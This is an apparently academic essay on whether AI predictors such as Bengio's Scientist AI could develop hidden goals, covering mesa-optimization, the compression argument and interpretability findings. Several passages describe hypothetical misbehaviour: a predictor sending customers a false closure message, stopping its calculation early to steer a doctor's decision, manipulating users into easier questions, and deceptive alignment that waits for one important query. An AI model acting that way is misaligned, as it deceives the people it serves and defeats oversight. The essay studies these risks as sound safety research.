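Calculation cannot supply missing evidence. Suppose people who take a certain vitamin catch fewer colds. The vitamin may prevent colds, or careful people may both take vitamins and avoid infection. If the two explanations fit the records equally well and start out equally likely, each has a posterior probability of 50%. A trial that gave the vitamin to people at random could show which is right.

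*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online post, objects to LawZero's plan on the grounds that actively seeking information is usually the best way to do science, so a system that can't do so will fall behind rivals that can. The post also says that nobody can work out which causal model is correct without either causal assumptions or actions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe what causes what. The author answered that a system relying on such assumptions would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist.

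A fixed dataset can contain more than this answer suggests, including the results of experiments that other people have run. If someone has already run the vitamin trial, the Predictor can learn from the results without running a trial itself. The objection is stronger for questions that nobody has tested.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, argues more broadly that a system that can choose what to look at, how long to think, which data to learn from and which experiments to run will be better at inference as well as at acting. For example, a medical trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would need. An agent can also decline to act, so in principle it should never do worse than a system that cannot act, as long as it has enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful.

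This is a good argument that a whole system benefits from being able to act, but it does not show that the part that computes posteriors has to do the acting. Given only the original records, 50% is the correct answer to the vitamin question, and the inference procedure only needs to report it. The trial supplies new evidence and so creates a new query. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes one way to divide the work, in which a language model proposes models as executable programs and separate parts of the system handle approximate Bayesian inference and experimental design.

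Bengio and colleagues reply to the objection in a similar way. They would leave decisions about searches, databases and experiments to people or to explicit outer code that people can audit. The Predictor would receive the results only as evidence, and its training would stay consequence-invariant. They accept that the complete system may be an agent. They say that if a learned component selects the tools, it should be judged by how much it improves results on the Predictor's training objective, not by its effects in the world.

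The designers' exact definition of that success matters. Suppose a program gives a 60% chance that a shop will be busy tomorrow, for an expected loss of 0.67 nats. Checking past sales might raise its confidence to 90% in one direction or the other, lowering the expected loss to 0.33. Sending customers a false message that the shop has closed would make the program almost certain that the shop won't be busy, lowering the loss to almost zero. If the program chooses the action that will leave it most certain, it should send the message.

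Under Bengio and colleagues' narrower condition, using a tool must reduce the approximation error on the current query. The false message would fail this test because it makes tomorrow more predictable without bringing the estimate closer to the posterior the program was meant to compute. However, they leave the design of an agent that uses tools outside their paper's scope, so how well the condition would work in practice is unknown.

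### How search for an answer could acquire wider aims

Running an experiment means acting on the world, but searching for a safe's combination or choosing the next calculation need not. These last two can have an epistemic objective and end when the program gives its answer. Either would need something more to extend beyond the query.

The theory in *Learning to select computations* assumes that computations have no external effects, but some of what a modern system does while it thinks does have them. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper about agents that operate software through its graphical interface, points out that a tool may both return information and carry out actions on the screen. A program that scores a tool call only by the information it returns will ignore the call's other effects, and so could cause harm without aiming to.

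A program could also choose when to stop calculating based on the effects its answer would have. Suppose its estimate starts at 50%, moves in small steps as it calculates, and would eventually reach 0% or 100%. Suppose also that a doctor will act on any report of 60% or more. If the program always finishes, the doctor acts half the time. If it stops as soon as the estimate reaches 60%, it reports 60% in five cases out of six and 0% in the rest, which raises the chance that the doctor acts from 50% to 83%. The average report is still 50%, and each one accurately summarises the calculations so far. Choosing when to stop for this reason requires an objective that scores the effects of the program's reports, and log loss on the current query does not score them.

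The objective might instead still be accuracy, but over more than one query. One known problem with question-answering systems, listed in Gwern's essay, is that their answers might manipulate users into asking easier questions. Suppose a hard question has an average loss of 0.6 nats and an easy one 0.1. An answer that adds 0.2 nats to the loss on the current query, but leads the user to replace ten hard questions with easy ones, reduces later loss by 5 nats. A program would give this answer if it minimized its total loss over all future queries, but not if it minimized only its loss on the current one.

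LawZero's Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over many answers. But a network without memory could still learn to give answers that make later questions easier if its training rewarded them.

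## What the compression argument establishes

The compression argument gets from short descriptions to hidden goals in five steps:

1. Training favours short descriptions.
2. When tasks vary enough, a general procedure that works out each answer at run time is shorter than a store of answers.
3. So training on varied tasks favours a general procedure.
4. The shortest such procedure is a search.
5. The objective of that search concerns outcomes in the world.

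The first three steps are not specific to search. They fit message passing or long division as well as they fit a chess program. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, nevertheless goes straight from pressure for compactness to "compact learned algorithms that implement their own internal search processes". The alternatives it considers are lookup tables and policies written out directly, so it leaves out general procedures that don't search. It adds that tasks which require planning benefit from search, but that is a separate reason and applies only to those tasks.

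### How strongly training favours short descriptions

Suppose someone wants to send a colleague the labels for a set of images they both have. They can send a rule for predicting the labels, plus any extra information needed to recover the labels exactly. The best rule is the one that makes the whole message shortest. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) uses this principle to predict what neural networks learn.

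If a crude rule takes 100 bits to write down and leaves half a bit per label to send, describing 500 labels takes 350 bits in total. An accurate rule that takes 1,100 bits and leaves nothing to send is longer for 500 labels but shorter for 10,000, where the crude rule would need 5,100 bits. The totals are equal at 2,000 labels. Preferring the shortest total description therefore doesn't always mean preferring the simplest rule, because more data can justify a longer one.

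Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell whether the handwritten digit in an image was smaller or greater than 5. The networks could use the digit's shape, its colour (which tended to go with the label), or a small pattern at the edge that identified which group of images it came from. As the amount of data grew, the networks changed which of these they relied on, much as an ideal compressor would.

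This is good evidence for step 1, but it also shows that the shortest solution may not be the most general. The most accurate solution was a Bayesian one that infers the probable group from the pattern and averages over the groups. It was also the longest, because it has to store many arbitrary patterns. The theory therefore predicts that networks adopt it only when they have plenty of data. With less data, pressure for short descriptions works against full inference.

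The preference for simple solutions also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines Muon, a fast alternative to ordinary gradient descent that developers have used for large language models. In one task, a network received one of four numbers from one of seven sources, each with its own code, and had to produce the matching output through one of seven channels. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel. With ordinary gradient descent, the network learned the common rule and gave the right output for the other 35. With a simplified version of Muon, it memorized the 14 combinations, fitting them perfectly but doing badly on the rest. The full version had similar trouble generalizing in a small language-model-style network. Gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first, so its solution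 is simple in that sense but need not be the shortest program.

Even a training method that explicitly rewards brevity can miss a short solution. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, gave networks strings of 0s and 1s and asked whether the number of 1s was odd. They built one network by hand and trained others from random starting points. Every network was perfect on the training data, but only the hand-built one coped with longer strings:

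| Network | Description length | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | About 870 bits | 100% |
| Trained to fit the data and be short | About 2.8 million bits | 60% |
| Trained only to fit the data | Not measured | 56% |

The short solution scored far better on the researchers' own objective, but training did not find it. Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated this problem, which they called reachability. Gradient descent improves a model gradually, so it may miss an algorithm that doesn't help until many of its parts are in place. They wrote that a process that picked the shortest source code could plausibly produce an optimizer, but that this was "less clear" for realistic training methods.

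A program can check whether the number of 1s is odd without a search, by keeping one bit and flipping it whenever it reads a 1.

### From stored answers to a general procedure

The best support for steps 2 and 3 comes from networks that compute posteriors. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three families of prediction problems. In one family, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. The training urns come from a fixed set, whose size the researchers varied.

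Suppose the training set has two urns. One urn's balls are 80% red and the other's are 20% red, and the rest are blue. A network is then given six red balls and four blue ones drawn from one of the urns. If it has memorized both urns, it can calculate the odds that the balls came from the redder one. Each red ball multiplies those odds by four and each blue ball divides them by four, so the odds are 16 to 1. The forecast for red is 16/17 × 80% + 1/17 × 20%, or about 76%. If the network instead treats every proportion of red as equally likely beforehand, it only needs to count the balls, and the forecast is (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 58%. Memorizing gives better forecasts for the two training urns, while counting is better for new urns and takes no extra storage as the training set grows.

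Wurgaft and colleagues found that their networks behaved like the memorizer when the set was small and like the counter when it was large. For sets of intermediate size, the networks behaved like the counter at first and drifted towards memorizing as training went on. A single formula described these changes:

log odds of memorizing = γN^(1−α)ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is the memorizer's advantage in accuracy on the training problems. K_M and K_G are the sizes of the memorizing and generalizing methods. The researchers estimated these sizes by running ordinary compression software on the code and data for each method. The first term grows during training and the second stays the same. After the researchers fitted the constants α, β and γ, the formula's probabilities correlated at 0.98 or higher with how closely the networks resembled each method.

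In this case, the compression argument works up to step 3, and the result is a Bayesian predictor. For regression problems, the general method was the ridge formula. Neither the counter nor the memorizer chooses actions or needs an objective. The measurements are of the networks' outputs, so they don't show how the networks calculated them.

The same study gives a reason for caution about step 3. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty β and memorized more, so a developer who makes a network larger may need more varied tasks to get a general procedure. But the formula also implies that the training time before memorization takes over grows faster than the number of tasks. With enough tasks, the two methods may give such similar answers that memorization never takes over.

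### Learning, search and control

Training can teach a network to learn. For example, a network that counts balls drawn from a new urn forecasts better as it sees more of them, even though its parameters no longer change. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Abram Demski calls this mesa-learning and says that it "may or may not involve search". The first three steps of the compression argument support only mesa-learning.

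Demski uses "mesa-search" to mean internal search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. "Mesa-control" is a broader term for any effective way of steering towards an objective, such as a thermostat's fixed rule or a memorized list of interventions that work. Demski pointed out in an earlier essay, *Selection vs Control*, that a controller need not represent its objective, so an observer may have to infer it.

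Demski describes a continuum from brute-force search, through methods that use a problem's structure, to lookup tables. A program that solves the regression example, finding the weight w that minimizes 6w² − 16w + 13, could fall almost anywhere on it. One program tries a million values of w and keeps the best. Another uses Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature to decide how far to move, and here reaches the answer in one step from any starting guess. A third uses calculus to write down w = 16/12 directly, and a fourth looks the answer up in a table.

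Only the lookup table is long, because it needs an entry for every possible set of examples. The other three programs take a few lines each and work on any examples, so pressure for short descriptions hardly distinguishes between them, and a limit on computing time favours the formula. In the comments on *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, its author made the related point that a network that took five steps of gradient descent before acting would not be very "search-like", because whatever set up its starting point and error signal would have done nearly all the optimizing.

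Demski concludes that worrying only about search is too narrow. If a searcher and a controller are equally effective at pursuing a bad objective, they are equally concerning. Disproving step 4 therefore wouldn't settle the matter, since a network could pursue outcomes without searching, but this makes step 5 more important. A critic objected that mesa-control seemed to include every competent policy, and Demski accepted that the definition needed narrowing. Demski wrote that a skilled question-answerer that considers nothing beyond the current question is not steering the world in any particular direction, even if its answers are bad.

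Demski also suggested that the important difference might be whether a system represents its objective explicitly. A system with a stored goal is more likely to develop further bad habits that serve the same end than a system that has merely learned one bad habit.

### What a run-time bit measures

In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, more varied tasks favour more bits of selection at run time. Each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities, but there are several ways to do that, so the model supports step 4 less directly than it seems to.

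Suppose one of a building's 1,024 cables is broken, and each is equally likely to be the broken one. Each cable has a different ten-digit binary number, and ten sensors each report one digit of the broken cable's number. After each report, a program crosses out the cables whose numbers don't match. The first report leaves 512 cables, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. This is Bayes' rule with likelihoods of 0 and 1. The program has performed ten bits of selection by elimination, and it has no goal by which to rank the cables.

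A route planner that picks the fastest of 1,024 routes also performs ten bits of selection. It has the whole map from the start, so its bits come from calculating and comparing travel times, whereas the cable program gets its bits from evidence in the query. If each sensor were wrong 10% of the time, its report would provide only about half a bit. The program would then usually finish with several plausible cables and a probability for each.

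The toy model does not distinguish between these programs. In the earlier example with 100 tasks, the best allocation under the model puts all the training into 20 run-time bits. If the tasks are fault reports, those bits could be 20 sensor readings, enough to find one cable among about a million, and the training would have gone into learning to read the sensors.

Even tasks that call for actions can work this way. If the network has to send a technician to one of the 1,024 cables, the rule "send the technician to the broken one" turns the posterior into an action, so inference supplies all ten bits of the choice. Search becomes useful when no simple rule links a good action to the evidence, as in the hash game, or to the posterior, as with the safe that has a million settings.

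Step 5 would not follow even if elimination counted as a search, because the search's objective would be epistemic. One could call elimination a search because it gives cables a score of 0 or 1 and keeps those that score 1, and step 4 would then be true of the cable program.

### The extra length of a goal

A further difficulty with step 5 is that a goal also takes bits to write down. The numbers in the following comparison are invented for illustration.

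Suppose an inference procedure, the core, is c bits long and answers the training queries well. A goal-directed predictor could contain the same core plus a goal of g bits. It would also need a w-bit wrapper to connect them, which checks whether an answer could affect the goal and changes the answer if so. The predictor's total length would be w + g + c bits.

If every extra bit halves a program's weight, the core has weight 2^−c and the goal-directed version has weight 2^−(w+g+c). The core's weight is therefore 2^(w+g) times that of the goal-directed version.

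The large number of possible goals, which supporters of the compression argument sometimes rely on, helps their case less than one might expect. The program must be able to detect where the description of its goal ends, so no goal's code can be the beginning of another's. This means the goals' weights can never add up to more than 1, however many goals there are. For example, four goals with the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1 and leave no room for a fifth. All the goal-directed versions together therefore weigh at most 2^−w as much as the core alone, or 1/1,024 as much if w = 10.

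The effect of this ratio depends on how training uses the weights. A process that always took the shorter program would take the core. One that picked a program at random in proportion to weight would pick the core at least 1,024 times as often as a version with a goal. In a weighted average of all the programs' answers, the goal-directed ones would have about 0.1% of the total weight, so they could change a probability by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

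More data would not necessarily reduce that share. A goal-directed version loses weight only when its answers are worse than the core's. One that behaved exactly like the core until a single important query would lose no weight before that query, so until then its low weight would come entirely from its extra length.

The ten-bit figure also depends on the programming language. As Shaw and colleagues explain, the length of a program's shortest description can differ between languages by up to a constant, which could easily be larger than ten bits. In a language with a built-in command for pursuing goals, the wrapper might take only one or two bits. For neural networks, the equivalent of choosing a language is choosing which parameter settings count as simple, and researchers can do this in many ways. So 1/1,024 is not an estimate for any real network. The calculation shows only that adding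 a goal to a complete inference procedure makes it longer.

### How a goal could shorten the program

A defender of the compression argument can deny that the goal-directed program has to contain the core. As in the surveillance-video argument, the program might contain only a goal and a general problem-solver, and work out the rest at run time. Suppose the core takes 5,000 bits when written out, but a problem-solver that can derive it takes 3,000. With ten bits of wrapper and a 40-bit goal, the whole program takes 3,050 bits. This is much shorter than the written-out core, and the limit of 1/1,024 no longer applies.

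Such a derivation may exist. But a program without a goal in the world could use the same problem-solver with an instruction such as "find the method with the lowest log loss and use it". If the instruction takes 20 bits, the program is 3,020 bits long, which is shorter than 3,050. This program performs a search, so step 4 holds, but its objective is epistemic.

The number of goals now matters more. All the goal-directed programs together have a weight of at most 2^−3,010, compared with 2^−3,020 for the program with the instruction. They could therefore outweigh it by up to 1,024 to 1, even though each program with a 40-bit goal is longer than the one with the instruction. If the instruction took only five bits, they could have at most 1/32 of its weight. The dispute is therefore about whether it takes more bits to instruct a program to predict accurately or to build one that predicts accurately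 as a means to another goal.

Defenders can say that the goal-directed program needs no instruction to predict well, because almost any goal gives it a reason to do so during training, but the program still has to discover that reason. According to Demski's summary of what Hubinger calls deceptive alignment, this requires an objective that extends over many rounds of training, and an understanding of the training process and the system's own place in it. Any of this that the program does not derive for itself has to be written into the wrapper, which makes the wrapper longer.

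A program that derives its methods also needs time to derive them. Chemists look up the boiling point of water rather than working it out from particle physics each time, even though a textbook without boiling points would be shorter. A network that starts afresh on every query would have to repeat the whole derivation within a fixed amount of computation. Partly for this reason, Hubinger and colleagues expected the ability to save intermediate results to make learned optimizers more likely. Derivation is therefore more plausible in a language model that writes out long reasoning than in a network that answers in one pass.

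Another reply is that a network that can answer almost any question would already have a planner in its core, because it must be able to answer "How could this company double its sales?" and to predict people who make plans. The wrapper might then only have to call that planner with a goal. If that took two bits, the limit would rise from 1/1,024 to 1/4.

The comparison does not hold for a network that only chooses actions. A program that accurately reports the chance of winning from every chess position still needs a way to turn those probabilities into moves. A rule that favours winning is therefore a necessary part of the shortest program that does the job. It is still uncertain which goal training will produce, as with the agent that might learn to seek red things instead of doors.

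Defenders can also reject the calculation because real training does not minimize description length, a claim that Shaw and colleagues' experiment supports. Gradient descent might reach a goal-directed network even if a shorter one without goals exists. But step 1 relies on the same preference for short descriptions, so someone who gives up that preference needs a different reason to expect goals, such as a training process that rewards the results of actions.

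### Which tasks support which steps

How much the argument establishes therefore depends on what the network is trained to do. The table is based on the assumption that the training method has a reasonably strong bias toward short solutions and can find them.

| Training task | Does it favour a general procedure? | Does it favour search? | Would the objective concern outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
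| A few simple, fixed problems | Usually not, since stored answers or simple rules are short enough | No | No |
| Varied probability questions with a simple shared structure, such as the urns | Yes | No, because counting or a formula is enough | No |
| Probability questions with a hard-to-find explanation, such as the safe | Yes | Yes, if there is enough computation and no shortcut | No, it measures fit with the evidence |
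| Varied questions that ask for a plan | Yes | Often | Yes, but the query supplies the outcome |
| Varied tasks that reward the results of actions | Yes | Often, though control may be enough | Probably, and it may not be the outcome the designers intended |

A general-purpose inference procedure would face all the kinds of question in the middle three rows. It might well learn to search, and it would have to score outcomes to answer questions about plans, but the query would determine how it scored them. If one query asked for a plan to double sales and the next asked about the weather, the shortest way to answer the second would not involve scoring outcomes by their effect on sales.

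## What networks trained to predict have been found to compute

Researchers can test some of these predictions by training small networks on problems whose exact posteriors they can calculate. The networks often learn to give answers very close to the posterior. It is harder to find out how they do it and whether they compare candidates along the way.

### Regression from examples

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on regression problems with 20 unknown weights. Every problem had new random weights and no noise. The network received pairs of inputs and outputs, then a new input whose output it had to predict.

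Twenty pairs are just enough to determine 20 weights. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 pairs and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of about 1. It could not have done this by looking up weights from its training. It was trained on 32 million sets of weights, and even the best of these for each new problem would have given an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 sets. The best of those would have given an error of about 0.5, but this network did about as well as the first.

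Garg and colleagues trained another network to predict the outputs of unfamiliar decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. After 100 examples, it did much better than standard algorithms, which build a tree by comparing possible questions and keeping the best. The network might make similar comparisons internally, but they measured only its accuracy, so its method is unknown.

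*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compares a transformer's regression predictions with those of several textbook methods. The most informative cases had too few examples to determine the weights. Suppose there are two weights, and the only example has inputs of 1 and 1 and an output of 2. Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fit perfectly. If both weights have the same bell-curve prior centred on zero, the posterior mean is (1, 1). The network's predictions consistently matched the posterior mean in such cases. With noise added, they matched ridge regression with the penalty that Bayes' rule gives for that amount of noise.

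The networks' behavior also depended on how many layers they had. In tests without noise, networks with one layer came closest to a single step of gradient descent, although the match was poor. Those with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, the right method for these problems.

Akyürek and colleagues also examined a trained network with probes, which are small extra models trained to read a quantity from the network's internal activity. In the earlier example with one weight, the ridge formula divided the sum of x times y, which was 8, by 6. The probes could read the equivalent of the 8 from around layer 7, and the weights themselves from around layer 12. They did much worse on a network trained on problems that all had the same weights, which could be solved without learning from the examples.

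This order fits the ridge formula, but it also fits gradient descent, because the slope that gradient descent follows, 6w − 8, contains the same sum. A probe can also find a quantity the network never uses, so the result is only suggestive.

### A prior over training tasks or over all tasks

A network that has seen only a few regression problems in training could do well by treating every new query as one of them. Suppose the training lines all have weights of 1 or 2, and a new query comes from a line with a weight of 1.4. With enough points, a predictor whose prior covers only the training lines estimates a weight of 1, the nearer of the two, while ridge regression estimates about 1.4.

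*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tests how the number of training tasks affects which method a transformer learns. Each regression problem had eight weights, some noise and up to 16 input-output pairs. The network behaved like the predictor that considers only the training tasks when there were up to about 64 of them, and moved towards ridge regression when there were more.

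More training data per task brought the network closer to the narrow predictor when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, more data brought it closer to ridge regression, although the narrow predictor would have had a lower training loss.

"Non-Bayesian" in the paper's title means that the network no longer used the training tasks as its prior. Its answers were still close to the exact posterior mean under a Gaussian prior over all possible weights.

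The threshold rose only in proportion to the number of weights, from about 32,768 tasks for 16 weights to about 65,536 for 32, while the range of possible tasks grows far faster. A stronger training penalty on large parameters lowered the threshold, and making a small network wider or deeper raised it. Both effects would be expected if networks tend toward simple solutions and larger networks can memorize more.

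Raventós and colleagues thought the learning process changed at the threshold. They trained some small networks for two million steps, and those above the threshold showed no sign of reverting towards the narrow predictor. But under the formula Wurgaft and colleagues later proposed, networks could still end up memorizing after much longer training, so two million steps may not have been enough to tell.

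The narrow predictor scores each training task by how well it fits the evidence, then averages over all of them rather than choosing one. Ridge regression doesn't need a list of tasks to choose from.

### Gradient descent inside a network

The ridge formula and gradient descent can give the same answers, so researchers have to look at a network's parameters to tell which it uses. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) does this for transformers trained to predict the next vector in a sequence. Each sequence followed its own random rule, so the network had to work out the rule from the earlier vectors.

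Transformers combine information from different parts of their input through an operation called attention. Von Oswald and colleagues showed mathematically that one layer of a simplified kind of attention can perform one step of gradient descent. In the earlier regression example, the points were (1, 2) and (2, 3). Starting from a weight of zero with a step size of 0.1, the first step gives a weight of 0.8, so the prediction for x = 3 is 2.4. An attention layer can get the same prediction without writing down the weight. It multiplies each earlier x by the new x and by the step size, giving 0.3 and 0.6. It then uses these numbers to combine the earlier values of y:

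0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.4

When the researchers trained a network with one such layer, its parameters ended up almost exactly as the theory predicted.

The deeper networks also learned to rescale the inputs, which made each step more effective. In the example, the ideal rescaling divides the new x by 6, turning 3 into 0.5. One step of size 1 then gives 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4, which is the ridge answer.

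A network can approximate this division using multiplication and addition. If u starts at zero and each layer adds 0.1 × (3 − 6u) to it, u becomes 0.3, 0.42 and 0.468, approaching 0.5. Multiplying by 8, the sum of x times y, gives predictions of 2.4, 3.36 and 3.744. Ordinary gradient descent makes the same predictions after one, two and three steps. The arithmetic can therefore be described as either gradient descent on a loss or approximate division.

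The evidence for standard transformers was less direct. A network with seven attention layers had about the same error as seven steps of the theoretical algorithm. This agreement is more impressive because the researchers had tuned the algorithm to perform well, not to imitate the network. The rescaled inputs and the predicted next item also became easier to decode with probes in later layers.

Von Oswald and colleagues called the learned process a mesa-optimizer "to emphasize that it is acquired through training". They described their result as a concrete toy example of what Hubinger and colleagues had discussed in theory. The term fits if gradient descent counts as optimization even without a stored loss. The one-layer network contains a step size and a starting point, but it never computes a loss or compares different weights.

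The objective is epistemic, so the label does not imply that the network has aims in the world. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the algorithm as finding the most probable rule for the current sequence, given the correct prior and likelihood.

A learned objective of this kind can still be wrong for a new task. The networks had learned to predict each item from the one before. When the researchers gave them ordinary regression problems, written as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, the networks treated y₁ as an input that should predict x₂, although the two were unrelated. Their predictions briefly got worse as the examples accumulated, then improved. Putting a specially trained marker between the pairs reduced the problem. This is a little like the agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors, except that the agent competently pursued the wrong outcome, while the networks made poor estimates.

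Even simple networks don't always learn to perform gradient descent. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) analyses a transformer with a single layer of simplified attention and identifies a condition under which training leads it to perform gradient descent. The paper finds that without that condition, the network generally learns something else.

### Tracking a hidden state

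In a hidden Markov model, unlike in regression, the thing to infer changes over time. Suppose a machine is either good or worn. A good machine makes a faulty part 10% of the time, and a worn one 50% of the time. Each night a good machine has a 10% chance of becoming worn, and a worn machine stays worn.

An inspector is 80% sure that the machine is good rather than worn, then finds a faulty part. A good machine makes faulty parts 10% of the time and a worn one 50%. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for good and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for worn, which normalize to about 44% and 56%. After the night's wear, the probabilities are 40% and 60%, so the chance that the next part is faulty is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 34%. Repeating these two updates, one for new evidence and one for the passage of time, is called the forward algorithm, which is sum-product on a chain.

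Several groups have looked for this kind of calculation in trained networks. *How transformers learn structured data* (2024) describes transformers trained on sequences generated by a tree of hidden variables, for which the sum-product algorithm gives exact posteriors. A filter controlled how many levels of the tree affected the data. The transformers' predictions came close to the exact ones, and during training they learned relationships between neighbouring items before more distant ones. The layers seemed to process the tree from the bottom up, one level at a time, much as sum-product passes messages up it.

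Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the beliefs themselves inside a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol. With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For one of their data-generating models, the points for all possible histories form a fractal. When they fitted a linear map from the transformer's internal activity to the triangle, the same fractal appeared. The activity also distinguished between beliefs that give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts further ahead.

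That result shows that the network represents the posterior over hidden states, but not how it updates that posterior. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tested the updating more directly, using hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. Each sequence came from a new random model, which was described to the network at the start, so the network had to learn a method that would work for any model of this size.

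The network was trained on sequences of 20 observations and tested on longer ones. The table shows the average error, in bits, in the uncertainty the network expressed. With five possibilities, complete uncertainty is about 2.32 bits.

| Network | Error at length 20 | Error at length 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000075 | 0.029 |
| Transformer without attention in its last two layers | 0.0016 | 1.79 |
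| Network of similar size with no attention or memory | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The second row shows that a network can do very well on sequences of the length it was trained on and still have learned a method that fails on longer ones. The full transformer did much better on longer sequences, and its error rose smoothly past the training length, which suggests that it had learned something close to a repeatable update rule. But its error at length 50 was still almost 400 times its error at length 20. In a separate comparison of network types, a transformer of about the same size had an error of 0.049 bits, far above the best result. The paper's description of the inference as "exact" is therefore a slight exaggeration.

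Even so, the accuracy is good evidence against a search that keeps only the most probable state at each step and forgets the others. In the machine example, a network searching this way would treat the machine as worn and forecast a 50% chance of another faulty part, instead of 34%. A network that did this regularly could not match the correct uncertainty so closely. Agarwal and colleagues also compared full probability distributions, because two forecasts can be equally uncertain while favouring different outcomes, and again found only small differences.

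Another of their tasks resembled a substitution cipher. Each of 20 symbols stood for a different symbol, and the network received one pair at a time. After 16 pairs, four possible symbols remain, and each should have a probability of 25%. There are about 2.4 billion billion possible ciphers, too many to memorize, but the network's average error was about 0.003 bits. This is inference by elimination, as in the search for a broken cable. Attention was spread widely in the early layers and concentrated in later layers on the symbols that were still possible.

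The type of network made a large difference. An LSTM, an older design that carries a running memory through the sequence, did about as well as the transformer on the cipher. On the hidden Markov models, its error was 0.41 bits, no better than the network with no memory. Mamba, a newer design that also carries a running memory and can control what it keeps, did better there than the transformer, with an error of 0.024 bits. So training does not produce an accurate general procedure in every kind of network.

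### Finding a path without comparing paths

Finding a route through a network of points looks more like search, since the usual methods explore possible paths until one reaches the goal. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this problem. Each query contained a list of one-way links, a starting point and a goal, and the transformer had to name the next point on a path to the goal.

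The transformers built up a set of reachable points for every point at once. In a chain of eight links from A to I, A's set at first contains only B, B's contains only C, and so on. Merging A's set with B's extends it to C, two links away. By then C's set reaches E, so merging with it extends A's set to four links. One more merge, with E's set, reaches I. The distance can double at each layer, so a few layers can cover a long path.

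This is closer to message passing than to a route planner that compares whole routes. The network does pick a next step that leads to the goal, which is a simple form of selection. But most of the computation happens earlier, during the merging, and the network doesn't rank complete paths.

The transformer learned the method less reliably as the graphs got larger. Giving it more parameters or letting it write out intermediate steps did not solve the problem.

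In this case, the query supplied the goal. The result weakens the assumption that a task that requires planning will produce a search over plans. It also means researchers can't rule out planning just because they find no ranked list of plans inside a network.

### Planning a rhyme

All these networks were fairly small, and researchers had chosen tasks whose solutions they already knew. This made the algorithms easier to recognize, but it also left the networks with much less to learn about which variables mattered.

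In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to that word.

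This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because changing the representation changed what the model wrote. It is also the clearest case so far of a network representing several candidates for something it will write later, with those candidates influencing the words in between.

Planning ahead in this way can still be purely epistemic. A network that predicts human poems should expect the second line to rhyme, and a good guess about the last word helps it predict the earlier ones. Suppose the line has a 70% chance of ending in "rabbit" and a 30% chance of ending in "habit". If "hungry" comes next 20% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second, its probability is

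0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.146.

The last word is then an unknown to average over, like the storm in the question about the bridge.

However, Claude was writing the poem, not just predicting someone else's. Its developers had also trained it to be a helpful assistant, so it was not a pure predictor. When a model writes, it is hard to tell a forecast of the last word from a plan to reach it, because each word the model chooses makes the expected ending more likely.

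One way to distinguish a predictor from a planner would be to give the model a half-written line that clearly leads to "habit". A predictor should switch to "habit", while a planner set on "rabbit" might steer the line back. But even steering it back would not be evidence of an aim that lasts beyond the poem, because the model might only be completing a rhyme that the user had asked for.

### How far language models depart from Bayes' rule

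If a language model had learned one general procedure for computing posteriors, its probabilities should be consistent with one another. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tests this with sets of bets. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a law will pass and a 50% chance that it won't. Someone could sell it a bet on each outcome for a total of £1.10, and because exactly one of the bets will pay £1, the model is certain to lose 10p.

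When the researchers asked related questions about future events in separate conversations, the answers could be exploited in this way more than half the time in almost every test. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma-4-31B-it. The models seem able to follow the rules of probability when their earlier answers are in the conversation, but their answers do not appear to come from the same set of beliefs each time.

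Papamarkou and colleagues cite similar evidence that language models' forecasts often depend on the order of independent draws from an urn. The order should not matter, so red, red, blue should lead to the same forecast as blue, red, red.

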